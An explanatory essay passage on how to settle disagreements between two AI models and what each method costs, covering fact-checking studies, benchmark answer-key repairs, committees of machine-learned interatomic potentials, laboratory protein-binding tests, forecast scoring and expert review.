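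Every step can take longer. Before anyone can search for a claim such as "they signed it ten days later", someone has to rewrite it to name the treaty and the earlier event. A model may cite a source for its date, but *DeepResearchEval* (2026) points out that confirming a source supports a claim does not confirm that the claim is true, so the referee still has to decide whether to believe the source.

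### From one date to fifty claims

For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) paid professionals to check 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. Three people judged each claim against up to ten web pages, at a total cost of about $7.50 per claim. An average answer contained 11 claims, so checking a whole answer cost about $85.

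Suppose A writes a page about the treaty that contains fifty claims. Looking them all up at $7.50 each costs $375. If B writes a page on the same treaty, a program can first find where the two pages conflict. *EdgeJury* (2026) does this for several models with one extra model call, which extracts the claims from one answer and labels each of the other answers as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim is marked as contested if any other answer contradicts it.

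Two pages on the same subject rarely cover the same points. Say B's page supports 26 of A's claims, contradicts 4 and doesn't mention the other 20. B may disagree with some of those 20, so the operator turns them into questions for B. B's answers contradict two of them, so the referee now looks up six claims for $45.

Suppose five of the fifty claims are wrong, and three of those are among the six disputed ones. The referee then finds three errors at $15 per error. Checking the other 44 claims costs $330 and finds the remaining two errors, at $165 per error, so it is worthwhile only if an error does more than $165 of damage.

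### What automatic fact-checking costs

Jerry Wei and colleagues automated these steps in the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which they introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). A language model splits an answer into statements that each contain one piece of information. It rewrites each statement so that it makes sense on its own, such as by replacing "the film" with the title, and drops any that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining statement, it runs five Google searches by default and decides whether the results support the statement.

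SAFE agreed with paid annotators on 72% of about 16,000 statements. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76 and the annotators right in 19. SAFE cost $0.19 per answer and the annotators $4. But the annotators could consult only preselected Wikipedia pages, while SAFE could search the whole web, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well people check facts with a search engine.

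In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three people full internet access and used their majority verdict as the standard. They also tested a simpler method, which compares each statement with a Wikipedia page and runs a single Google search only if the page doesn't support it. It was cheaper and more accurate than SAFE, whose extra searches often returned duplicates and whose short snippets sometimes misled the model.

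Claims in long research reports are harder to check, because the evidence is often spread over several papers. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) introduces a checker, DeepFact-Eval, that reads whole documents and runs follow-up queries on them. It can check related claims together to save money.

| Checker | Material | Cost | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Biographies | $0.49 per answer | 84.5% |
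| Wikipedia, then one search | Biographies | $0.07 per answer | 89.3% |
| SAFE | Research reports | Negligible | 55.9% |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | Research reports | $0.21 per claim | 76.3% |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | Research reports | $1.16 per claim | 83.4% |

On the research reports, SAFE was less accurate than a checker that accepted every claim, which would have been right about 59% of the time. All the figures in the table come from models that are now old. With GPT-5, DeepFact-Eval reached 87.2%. Better models may not make lookup much cheaper, because search engines charge too. In *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a Claude agent checked news-style articles. Each check cost about 18 cents, roughly two thirds of which was search fees.

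At these prices, an operator can afford to have the program check the 44 claims on which A and B agree, but should not let it overrule the two models. If the claims are as easy as those in the biographies, a checker that is right 89% of the time will flag about six of the 44, probably including both errors and four or five correct claims. The program works best as a third opinion, with the human referee settling any disagreements it raises. Having the referee review those six claims costs about $45, compared with $330 for all 44.

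#### Where programs lose accuracy

Comparing the claim with the evidence is the last step and often the easiest. In *JointCQ* (2025), a small model's verdicts matched human ones on 91.4% of 93 claims that the search results could settle. Most of the problems arose earlier, in isolating the claims and writing the queries. Niwa and colleagues found that six models differed little when given the exact passage that decided the claim. The four small open models fell behind when they had to find that passage among up to ten pages. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 lost some accuracy when given a long extract instead of the passage, but almost none from having to choose among pages.

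In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had one small model check claims first against a small store of relevant evidence and then against full collections, such as about twenty million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower with the full collections, and letting the model search repeatedly did not recover the loss. Even with the small stores, repeated searching took two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain.

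More searching cannot help when the system already has the evidence. With the small stores, the system wrongly declared 34 claims undecidable, though it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. In one case, the model read a sentence about Labor Day correctly and reasoned that it refuted the claim, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A validation rule detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

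For political claims, finding the right material still seems to matter most. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested 15 models and concluded that even those with web search need relevant summaries selected for them.

### Specialists who review only disputed lookups

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues also tested disagreement routing directly. Specialists with PhD-level knowledge checked claims from AI-written reports in their own fields, including hidden test claims whose status the researchers knew. The specialists were right on only 60.8% of the test claims. At least four in five of the test claims contained a planted error, so rejecting every claim would have scored higher.

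The specialists then reviewed only the claims on which an AI checker disagreed with the current verdict, and they could compare the evidence for both sides. After three rounds with successively stronger checkers, the verdicts were right on 90.9% of the test claims. The number of claims needing review fell from 621 at the start to 361, 247 and finally 182. Reviewing a dispute took about 55% as long as checking a claim from scratch in the first round and about 30% as long in the other two, according to the published shares of expert time. Some of this saving came from the specialists' growing familiarity with the reports, but it supports the idea that two conflicting answers, with the evidence for each, are easier to judge than one answer alone.

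### When lookup stops being cheap

#### Sources that copy one another

If B cites five websites for 13 March and four of them copied the fifth, B has one source. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that at least 18.9% of 200,000 news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. They also gave language models reports containing false claims about invented people. One small model, phi4, accepted 21% of the false claims when it saw a single report and 90% when it saw three identical reprints instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none once they added a note that all the reports came from one wire story.

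The referee can misjudge a source here because a claim repeated on many pages can look authoritative. To avoid this, she has to trace each page back to where its information came from, which *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) calls its "evidence root", and count the roots instead of the pages. Tracing five websites can turn one lookup into six. Software can do part of this tracing. The text-matching program that Metales and colleagues used linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the copies that a language model had reworded.

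#### Conflicting figures

Two official figures for a city's population can both be right if one covers the city proper and the other includes its suburbs. The claim is then at fault because it doesn't specify the area. Adding that detail takes a minute once somebody notices it's missing.

A referee who stops at the first source may rule for the wrong model if the figure there is wrong. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues estimate in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another statement there. More than half of the contradictions they collected concerned numbers, and many of those involved figures that differed by just one, such as consecutive years. Their annotators reviewed 21 passages on average before calling a fact consistent. When two models disagree and each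 names its source, the referee can skip much of this search because both conflicting passages are already in hand.

#### Facts that change

The answers to 46% of the questions that Niwa and colleagues used can change over time. If A learned the name of a company's chief executive in 2024 and B in 2026, they may give different names that were each correct at the time. The referee must therefore check that her source applies to the date in question. Benchmark designers can avoid this problem, as in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which includes only questions that specify a date or have answers that never change. An operator can add a date too, but a ruling about today's chief executive expires when the company appoints a new one. Each ruling then settles fewer disputes, so the cost per dispute rises.

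#### Events that never happened

Suppose A says that the parties never amended the treaty and B says that they did. Finding one amendment proves B right, but finding none proves A right only if the record is complete for that treaty and period. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) gives this rule to the models it tests. *LLMpedia* (2026) warns that a model judge without an explicit rule treats evidence that doesn't mention a claim as refuting it.

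One lookup settles this dispute if a complete register of amendments exists. Otherwise, there is no clear point at which to stop searching, unless a source explicitly reports that the event did not happen. For example, one claim in the Japanese collection was that nobody had announced the abolition of a gift-tax exemption. The annotators could confirm it because a page reported the decision to keep the exemption.

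#### Facts behind barriers, or recorded nowhere

Sometimes the referee cannot find or open a source. A paywall adds a subscription fee, and an undigitised archive may require a journey. Automatic referees face a further barrier because many websites use a robots.txt file to ask AI crawlers to stay away. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file excluded at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. An automatic referee that respects these requests therefore loses good sources faster than bad ones, and its operator has to pay for access or have a person check the source.

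If nobody recorded a fact, spending more on the search will not settle a disagreement about it. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) notes that a claim can be true or false even when the available evidence cannot settle it. Niwa and colleagues' annotators left 29% of claims unsettled, although nearly every claim came with pages to read. A wider search would probably have settled some of these, since the researchers had excluded PDF files and all sites outside a list of trusted domains. An operator needs to set a spending limit for such cases and give the verdict "not settled" when it is reached.

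### Correcting the answer key

The writer of a factual benchmark has to look up every answer in advance, and some of those lookups fail too. SimpleQA, which OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), has 4,326 short questions, and at least two people supplied links for each answer. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues reduced the set to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and dropped 809 questions because the publishers of the sources restrict AI crawlers.

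The team then compared the original links with the answers of several models that could search the web. They removed 145 (12%) of the 1,218 remaining questions. Of these, 101 were ambiguous or had sources that gave different answers, and 44 had sources that differed from the reference number by more than 5%. The team also corrected other answers and links, including dates that were more or less precise than the question required. The share of faulty questions in the original set was probably lower, because the team had often kept the questions that three leading models all got wrong, and faulty questions are more likely to be among those.

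The answer key also now gives acceptable ranges for numerical answers. For the longitude of Lilongwe, it accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022 degrees. Adding the ranges alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4.

Older answer keys have similar faults. When Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues reviewed the cases in which DeepFact-Eval disagreed with two other fact-checking benchmarks, its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on one and from 82.0% to 93.0% on the other. The benchmark's label was wrong or debatable in roughly three out of five or more of these disagreements. An operator who uses an existing answer key to settle disagreements should therefore recheck the source when a strong model contradicts the key.

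### False facts that both models have learned

Models that learned from the same web pages may repeat the same false date, and then nobody looks it up, although a lookup would take only minutes. In Ding's small sample, all four models failed six of the 46 science questions, and the models gave the shared wrong answers with high confidence. Methods that save computation by consulting a second model only when the first is unsure will miss such confident errors. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) reports that one such method cut computation by up to 28% while keeping 95% of the benefit.

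Some false facts are less likely than others to spread this way. According to *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), models trained on contradictory documents tend to prefer the correct answer, but they may not when the errors are consistent with one another. A misprint on one website will probably not mislead two models, but a wrong date that fifty websites have copied might.

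The copied date would also mislead a careless referee, because a web search returns the same fifty pages the models learned it from. Looking up every claim the models agree on helps only if the referee consults a source closer to the event, such as the treaty register. The Wikipedia-first method is good value, but it offers little protection here because nearly every language model was trained on Wikipedia.

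An operator who can't afford to check every claim at its source can start with the most important ones, those that answer the question directly. In the Japanese collection, only a quarter of the claims did this, and all six models checked them less accurately than the supplementary claims. A page of fifty claims would have about twelve direct answers. If one of the twelve is already among the disputed claims, checking the other eleven adds $82.50 to the $45 for the disputed claims. The total of $127.50 is about a third of the cost of checking the whole page.

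## Science and forecasting: settling by measurement or by waiting

A lookup can't settle a question if nobody has recorded the answer. In science, someone can often produce the answer with a long calculation or a laboratory test. Either takes much more work than a lookup, but the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and others can repeat the work. Settling a disagreement about a forecast requires waiting, because nobody can produce the outcome early.

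### Calculating only where the networks disagree

Chemists who simulate molecules need the energy of each arrangement of atoms, because it determines the forces that move the atoms. Their usual reference method is density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the equations of quantum mechanics. DFT is slow, and a simulation may need energies for millions of arrangements. A *machine-learned interatomic potential* is a model, often a neural network, trained on DFT results to predict energies in a tiny fraction of the time. But it can be badly wrong, without warning, about arrangements unlike those in its training data.

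A committee of such networks can show where more DFT calculations would help. Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026), in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, describe a loop of four steps:

1. Generate candidate arrangements, usually by running a simulation with the current networks.
2. Predict the energy of each candidate with every network in the committee, typically three to eight of them, and measure how far the predictions spread.
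3. Run DFT on candidates for which the spread exceeds a threshold.
4. Add the results to the training data, retrain the networks and start again.

The loop ends when the networks agree closely enough on the arrangements that matter for the task.

Smith, Nebgen and colleagues (2018), in *Less is more*, used five networks to build a potential for organic molecules made of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen. Their program drew molecules at random from databases, predicted the energy of each with all five networks, and computed

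ρ = σ/√N,

where σ is the standard deviation of the five predictions and N is the number of atoms. Errors on individual atoms partly cancel, so the total error grows roughly with √N, and dividing by √N makes small and large molecules comparable. The program kept a molecule if ρ exceeded 0.23 kcal/mol (kilocalories per mole, a unit of energy).

The program then looked for distorted versions of the molecules it had kept. In one method, it simulated heating a molecule from 300 to 1,000 kelvin and computed ρ at every step. As soon as ρ exceeded the threshold, it stopped the simulation and sent that arrangement to DFT. It collected tens of thousands of disputed arrangements before each retraining, because retraining after every calculation would have taken far too long.

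The researchers chose the threshold by testing an early committee on structures with known DFT energies. They counted an error as large if the worst of the five predictions was off by more than 1.5 kcal/mol, again after dividing by √N.

| | Share of structures | Share with a large error | Typical error of the average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread above the threshold | 58% | 44% | 7.4 kcal/mol |
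| Spread below the threshold | 42% | about 1% | 1.5 kcal/mol |

The threshold caught 98% of the large errors, but more than half of the structures it flagged had no large error. The definition of a large error also makes the committee look a little better than it is, since five predictions that are far apart can't all be right. Used only as a filter, this committee would have saved 42% of the calculations. Larger savings have to come from retraining, because each DFT result also improves the predictions for similar molecules, which settles many later disagreements without further DFT calculations.

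An earlier potential by the same group, ANI-1, had needed 22 million DFT calculations on exhaustively sampled small molecules. On a new benchmark of mostly larger molecules, a potential trained on the committee's data matched ANI-1 with about a tenth as many structures. With 5.5 million structures, a quarter as many, it outperformed ANI-1 about fivefold. The tenfold reduction is better evidence for the selection method, because the training molecules at that stage were slightly smaller than ANI-1's. By 5.5 million structures, the researchers had also added amino acids, pairs of molecules and other new material, which must account for some of the improvement.

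The committee cost little to train. Training one network took 40 minutes per million structures on one graphics processor. Even retraining all five on the full 5.5 million structures in each of the project's 37 cycles would have taken less than 700 hours, or about $1,400 at an assumed $2 an hour. At an assumed 10 cents per DFT calculation, reducing 22 million calculations to 2.2 million saves nearly $2 million.

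Later results vary. According to Chepkasov and colleagues, who reviewed more than 70 studies, tenfold savings are common for potentials that cover a single substance or system. One committee needed only 814 calculations to describe liquid water, several forms of ice and the surface between water and air. *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025) reports only a twofold saving, since choosing structures by disagreement worked about as well as choosing twice as many at random. A committee can also flag more disagreements than researchers can settle. In *MP-ALOE* (2025), the first committee consisted of three existing potentials of different designs. Each cycle flagged about 500,000 structures, and the researchers had to reduce that number before running DFT.

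### When the committee misjudges its error

Chepkasov and colleagues warn that the committee's disagreement was only weakly related to its true error in several recent comparisons. For example, Beck, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models*, found that disagreement about energy correlated weakly with true error for most molecules in a standard collection. Disagreement about forces predicted error better on the same molecules.

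Routing can still be useful when the correlation is weak, because a false alarm wastes only one calculation. Large errors that the networks agree on do more harm, but Beck and colleagues found few of them for most of their committees. They found more when the committee was a single network with several output layers, or "heads", that had trained on overlapping data, probably because the heads had learned some of the same mistakes.

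Other researchers found that disagreement between networks correlated strongly with the true error (*AiiDA-TrainsPot*, 2025). Their software fits a line to this relationship and uses it to convert the largest error a user will accept into a threshold for disagreement. This calibration needs DFT results for structures on which the networks agree as well as for disputed ones.

The makeup of the candidate pool can also distort a committee's choices. *Force-Aware Neural Tangent Kernels for Scalable and Robust Active Learning of MLIPs* (2026) used a pool with many more structures from some chemical reactions than from others. The committee spread its choices erratically across the reactions. Methods that compare structures by how a trained network represents them spread their choices more evenly.

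### Why this case suits routing so well

A density functional theory (DFT) calculation takes enough computing time to be worth avoiding, while the networks' predictions take almost none. The candidates are practically unlimited, so no one can check them all. The calculation gives practically the same result whoever runs it. It is also no less reliable on the cases where the networks disagree, unlike the judgment of a specialist who finds those cases hard too.

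DFT is this accurate a judge only because the networks' task is to reproduce it. If the question is what a real molecule does, DFT can be wrong too, since it is an approximation and exists in several versions that give different energies. The first committee in *MP-ALOE* was trained on one version, while the researchers were collecting data with another. Finding out which version is closer to nature requires an experiment, because running either one more often cannot show it.

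### Laboratory tests

Suppose a company wants a protein that attaches to a particular target, such as a receptor on human cells, as a possible basis for a drug. Model A predicts that a new design will bind to the target, and model B predicts that it won't. A laboratory can make the protein and measure whether it binds. In the most common method, surface plasmon resonance, a technician fixes the protein to a sensor and passes the target over it in increasing concentrations. If the target binds, the light reflected from the sensor changes.

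Adaptyv, a Swiss company that runs such tests to order, gives an example quote on its ordering system's demonstration page of $99 per design plus $17.49 for materials. According to a third-party guide, skills.sh's *Adaptyv Bio Foundry API*, results take about 21 days. Other companies advertise faster service. GenScript's *Meet the AIDD Agent* offers binding data in as little as four days for small proteins, and a fuller set of tests in seven to ten. Twist Bioscience's *For AI drug discovery* lists 8 to 11 business days for proteins made in human cells and 11 to 14 for those made in hamster cells. Making the protein is a large part of the cost. Twist charges at least $127 for one purified antibody.

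A laboratory can test hundreds of designs at once, so the delay depends on the number of rounds and hardly at all on the number of disputes. Thirty-seven cycles like those of Smith and colleagues would take more than two years at 21 days per round, or about five months at four days per round. An operator who waits three weeks for each round should send large batches and accept that some tests will be redundant.

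On 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that GPT-6 models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), gives the laboratory results. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins for five targets, and specialised models then supplied the sequences and chose which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets, including at least one for every target. In a second experiment, the models had the much easier task of changing proteins that already worked. They rewrote the parts of six small antibodies that touch the target, and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound.

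At Adaptyv's example price, testing the 322 designs would cost about $37,500, or $1,070 for each one that binds, which is a reason to improve predictions before testing. If the company only wants a protein that works, it should start with the designs that both models expect to bind, rather than those they disagree on. Testing the disputed designs makes sense if the aim is to improve the models, or if the designs both models expected to bind have failed.

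A larger experiment shows how much a ranking can save. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), two Claude models designed proteins for 16 targets and ranked 30 designs for each target. In the three largest groups of designs, 28% of all designs bound, compared with 49% of those ranked first. At $116.49 per test, each success costs about $420 when testing every design and $240 when testing only those ranked first. The ranking relied mostly on software that predicts how two proteins fit together, but that software could not identify in advance the targets for which few designs would bind. Median scores were 0.68 to 0.70 for the three targets with the fewest successes and 0.72 for two targets with many.

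### What a failed test leaves open

Shanehsazzadeh sent the designs to two laboratories, Adaptyv and Twist Bioscience, which each made and measured the proteins without seeing the other's data. Adaptyv confirms that it did not know which Claude model had made each design. The laboratories' results agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured. If the two are equally accurate and err independently, each is right about 94% of the time. That accuracy is good for settling disagreements, but the measurements are much less repeatable than a calculation.

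A result of "no binding" can have several causes. Adaptyv, which makes proteins without living cells, could not produce 61 of the proteins. Twist used human cells and found that five of those 61 do bind. One target clumped together and stuck to everything, so neither laboratory got a usable result for 120 designs aimed at it. Twist tested another target while it was attached to a partner protein that covers part of its surface, which could have blocked designs aimed there.

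A negative result is much stronger if a protein already known to bind does so in the same test. None of the 90 designs for a bacterial protein called MBP bound, but a known binder did, so the target was working. For another target, the known binders could not be produced either, so a failure there proves less. Even a sound negative result may miss a design that binds very weakly, because the highest concentration tested was usually one micromolar.

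Positive results can mislead too. Adaptyv reported one design as a weak binder, but its signal jumped in a square step instead of rising in a curve, which suggests a change in the liquid rather than binding. Twist saw no response, and Shanehsazzadeh counted the design as a failure. Comparing the two laboratories' results removed one of Adaptyv's 336 positives and added 19.

The test also shows only whether the protein binds. If A and B both predict binding but at different places on the target, a positive result doesn't show which is right. Someone would have to determine the structure of the two proteins together, and nobody did that for any of these designs. A single failure doesn't discredit the model that made the design either, because with a success rate of 11%, about nine in ten designs should be expected to fail.

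### Quick checks that can refute an answer

Before measuring anything, a referee can check whether either answer fails a condition that every correct answer must meet. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic. The last digit of 4 × 28 + 15 must be 7, because 4 × 8 ends in 2 and 2 + 5 = 7. This rules out 138 but not 137, which is also wrong because the answer is 127.

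Physics offers many such rules. Suppose a 2 kg ball moving at 3 m/s hits a resting 1 kg ball, and they bounce apart without losing energy. A gives final speeds of 1 and 4 m/s, and B gives 2 and 3 m/s. Momentum, which is mass times speed, was 6 before the collision, so it must be 6 afterwards. A's answer gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 6, while B's gives 7, so B is wrong. That doesn't yet prove A right, because 2 and 2 m/s would also conserve momentum, but conservation of energy rules that answer out. Together, the two laws leave only A's answer and one in which the first ball continues at 3 m/s and the second stays at rest, which is impossible if they collide. Rules that can each only refute an answer may therefore confirm one together, if they exclude every other answer.

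Biology has similar checks. In DNA, the letter A pairs with T and C with G, and the two strands run in opposite directions, so the partner of ATGCC is GGCAT. A partner strand must contain as many Gs as the original has Cs, and so on for the other letters. Counting letters rules out GGCAA but not GCGAT, which has the right letters in the wrong order. A complete check is also quick, because a program can compare the strands letter by letter. There is no complete check for a claim about what the DNA does in a cell.

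How much passing a check should raise confidence in an answer depends on which errors the models tend to make. If wrong answers had random last digits, one in ten would pass the last-digit check, and passing would raise an answer's chance of being right from 50% to about 91%. But a mistake only in the tens column, as with 137, leaves the last digit correct, so passing the check adds little confidence if most of the models' mistakes are of this kind.

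A language model can also check an answer correctly and then ignore the result. Kawada and Kellis gave twelve models candidate answers from outside sources, such as tools, in more than ten million trials. Some models rejected a wrong answer when asked to judge it but used it when asked to solve the problem, up to 99.4% of the time on scientific tasks. They were also more likely to adopt a wrong answer that they might have given themselves. An operator should therefore run the checks in a separate program that discards any answer that fails, and collect both models' answers before showing either model the other's.

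### Forecasts and the cost of waiting

When two models disagree about the future, the outcome will usually settle the matter without anyone's help. Suppose a firm has to decide in March whether to import parts early, because the government may impose a tariff in June. Model A puts the chance of the tariff at 70% and Model B at 40%. By July the firm will be able to check in a minute whether the tariff came, but that is too late for its decision.

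The outcome in July will be only weak evidence about which model forecasts better. Even if A's 70% is exactly right, there is a 30% chance of no tariff, in which case B's forecast would look better. Forecasters usually compare records by the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If A's 70% forecast is exactly right every time and B always forecasts 40%, A needs about 25 unrelated questions to have a 95% chance of the lower, and so better, total. Questions that depend on the same election or war provide less evidence, because their outcomes are correlated.

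In March, disagreement can show where research would be useful. Suppose importing early costs $30,000 in storage, and an unexpected tariff would cost $60,000. The firm should import early if the chance of a tariff exceeds 50%, so A's and B's forecasts lead to opposite decisions. If the forecasts had been 65% and 95%, they would have been just as far apart, but the firm would import early either way and have no reason to investigate.

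The same figures give an upper limit on the value of the research. If the firm trusts both models equally, it puts the chance of the tariff at 55% and imports early for $30,000. Suppose an analyst could establish in March which forecast is right. If it is A's, the firm still pays $30,000. If it is B's, the firm waits, at an expected cost of $24,000. The average is $27,000, so the analyst's answer is worth at most $3,000. Knowing the outcome itself would be worth $13,500, because the firm would pay for storage only if the tariff were coming. Nobody can know the outcome in March, but the firm may be able to delay its decision. If a supplier will hold the parts until June for $5,000, the firm can learn the outcome before deciding, for less than that knowledge is worth.

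Research is most useful when the models disagree about a fact that can already be checked. Model A may assume that parliament votes before the summer recess, while model B assumes that it votes in the autumn. Checking the published timetable settles the question in minutes, and either model can then revise its forecast. If the models agree on the available facts and still differ about how a minister will behave, more research will probably change little. The firm can then average the two forecasts, or give more weight to the model with the better record on similar questions.

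#### Disputes over how a question resolved

Sometimes people disagree about the answer even after the event. Suppose the question is whether two countries will sign a trade agreement by 30 June. Their negotiators initial the text on 29 June, and their ministers sign it on 3 July. Nobody disputes these facts, but A's supporters may say that initialling counts as signing. Waiting won't help, because the question doesn't define "sign", just as the date parsers had no rule for "03/04/2026".

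The official record can also change. For example, a forecast that the economy will grow by more than 2% in a quarter would be right if the first estimate is 2.1%, but wrong if that estimate is later revised to 1.9%. Both figures come from the right source, so the forecasting question should specify which release counts.

Whoever writes the question can prevent most such disputes by naming the source, the deadline with its time zone, the treatment of revisions, and a person with no money on the outcome to decide what the wording leaves open. But a carefully worded question can differ from what people want to know. Suppose a firm wants to know whether an agreement will be in force by 30 June, and the question is "Will the ministers' signatures appear in the official gazette by 30 June?" A delay at the printer could make the answer "no" when the agreement is already in force.

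## Questions that only experts can judge

Some disputes can't be settled by a record, a test run or a measurement. If a patient with joint pain has borderline blood test results, a rheumatologist has to weigh them against the patient's rash, fatigue and what she knows of similar patients. It also takes someone with years of training to judge whether a contract clause would hold up in court or which of two business plans is sounder.

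### What an expert's ruling costs

The best-documented costs come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and finance. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience compared finished work without being told which pieces came from a person and which from a model. A first review took 109 minutes on average, while doing the task took 404. At median US wages, the review cost $86, about a quarter of the $361 it cost to do the task.

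The true price is probably higher than $86, which is based on a wage of about $47 an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues note that people this experienced earn more than the median. At an assumed $400 an hour, a lawyer's review of the same length would cost about $730.

Two experts agreed on 71% of the comparisons. If each comparison has one right answer and the experts err independently, each expert is right about 82% of the time (the accuracy a for which a² + (1 − a)² = 0.71). An automated grader that OpenAI trained for the same job agreed with the experts 66% of the time, so on the same assumptions it is right about 75% of the time. The grader's rulings cost almost nothing, so paying $86 for an expert's ruling makes sense only if a wrong ruling does more than about $1,100 of damage. That threshold is lower if the grader and the experts share mistakes, such as a weakness for tidy formatting,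 because the grader is then right less than 75% of the time.

Longer answers cost more to judge. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), the company Sovrano AI had 47 business specialists judge six models' answers to 413 questions about managing companies in Europe. An expert needed about five hours to judge the six answers to one question. With two experts per question, the whole exercise took more than 4,000 hours. The company paid the experts a monthly stipend based on early-career salaries rather than an hourly rate. At GDPval's $47 an hour, each expert's five hours on a question would cost about $235.

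The experts often disagreed. Arnal and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the experts' overall preferences, τ was 0.34, which means two experts put a pair of answers in the same order about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A language model used as a judge agreed more with individual experts (0.47) than they did with each other. Arnal and colleagues consider this an artefact, because the model scored the best answers higher and the worst ones lower than the experts did. But spreading out the scores doesn't change the order of the answers, and τ depends only on that order. The model may instead have been more consistent from one question to the next.

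In medicine, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. HealthBench is an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians decide whether a model's answer to a health question meets a written criterion, for example on when to refer someone to emergency care. Nearly every case had just two judges, and they split on 22.5% of cases. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the physicians passed 77% of the answers, and two people who passed 77% at random would split on only 35%.

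Some of what experts know is also written down. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, used a language model to compare 985 clinical criteria from a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional, with medical guidelines. The guidelines supported 881 of the criteria (89%), contradicted 28 and did not settle the other 76. Before paying for a specialist, an operator should therefore check whether a guideline settles the disputed point. Someone may still have to judge whether the guideline fits the patient.

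### Why money doesn't quickly buy more experts

A hospital can rent more computing power within minutes. It can also offer a higher salary to attract another radiologist, but it will probably hire one away from another hospital. Training a new radiologist takes more than ten years in Britain, where the health service already has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecast that the shortfall will reach 40% by 2028.

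You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, describe this kind of shortage with a ratio they call *verification pressure*:

Λ = R·C/B.

R is the number of claims that arrive in a given period, B is the reviewers' capacity in that period, and C is the cost of obtaining decisive evidence on one claim. C equals the raw cost of a check divided by its decisiveness, a number between 0 and 1. A proof may take months to check, but its decisiveness is close to 1 because the check settles the matter. A noisy experiment can take as long and settle far less.

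Reviewers can check everything if Λ is 1 or less, and a share of 1/Λ if it is higher. Suppose two models read 1,000 patients' files a week and disagree on 200 of them, a ruling takes half an hour, and the hospital's specialists have 80 hours a week available. The disputes need 100 hours, so Λ is 1.25 and the specialists can rule on 80% of them. If they had to check all 1,000 files, Λ would be 6.25 and they could check only 16%. Disagreement routing reduces Λ at once by lowering R, while higher pay raises B only slowly. But if a ruling is only half decisive, C doubles and the specialists can properly settle only 40% of the disputes.

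You and colleagues also ask how well decisions reflect true quality when reviewers can't check everything and fall back on easier signals, such as how polished a text looks. If q is the share of items checked and r is the variance of the errors in those signals relative to the variance of true quality, they put the correlation between scores and quality at

1/√(1 + (1 − q)²·r).

With half the items checked and r = 4, this gives a correlation of 0.71. However, the formula blends a checked and an unchecked score for every item, whereas the paper describes checking some items and not others. For that process, (1 − q)² should be 1 − q, and the correlation is only 0.58. The paper doesn't measure Λ or r in any field, so it explains how a shortage does harm but not how severe the shortage is. It also assumes that reviewers choose items at random. An operator can do better by starting with the disputes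 in which an error would do the most damage.

### Experts checking an exam that experts wrote

Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions written by specialists in many subjects. After critics reported wrong answers in it, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had other specialists, mostly researchers with a master's degree or a doctorate, review the whole exam for *HLE-Verified*.

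In the first of two stages, outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution separately. Several AI models attempted each question eight times, and a group of internal experts then decided whether the question could stay unchanged. In the second stage, two teams independently proposed corrections to questions that seemed repairable, models looked for inconsistencies, and the internal experts chose or combined the proposals.

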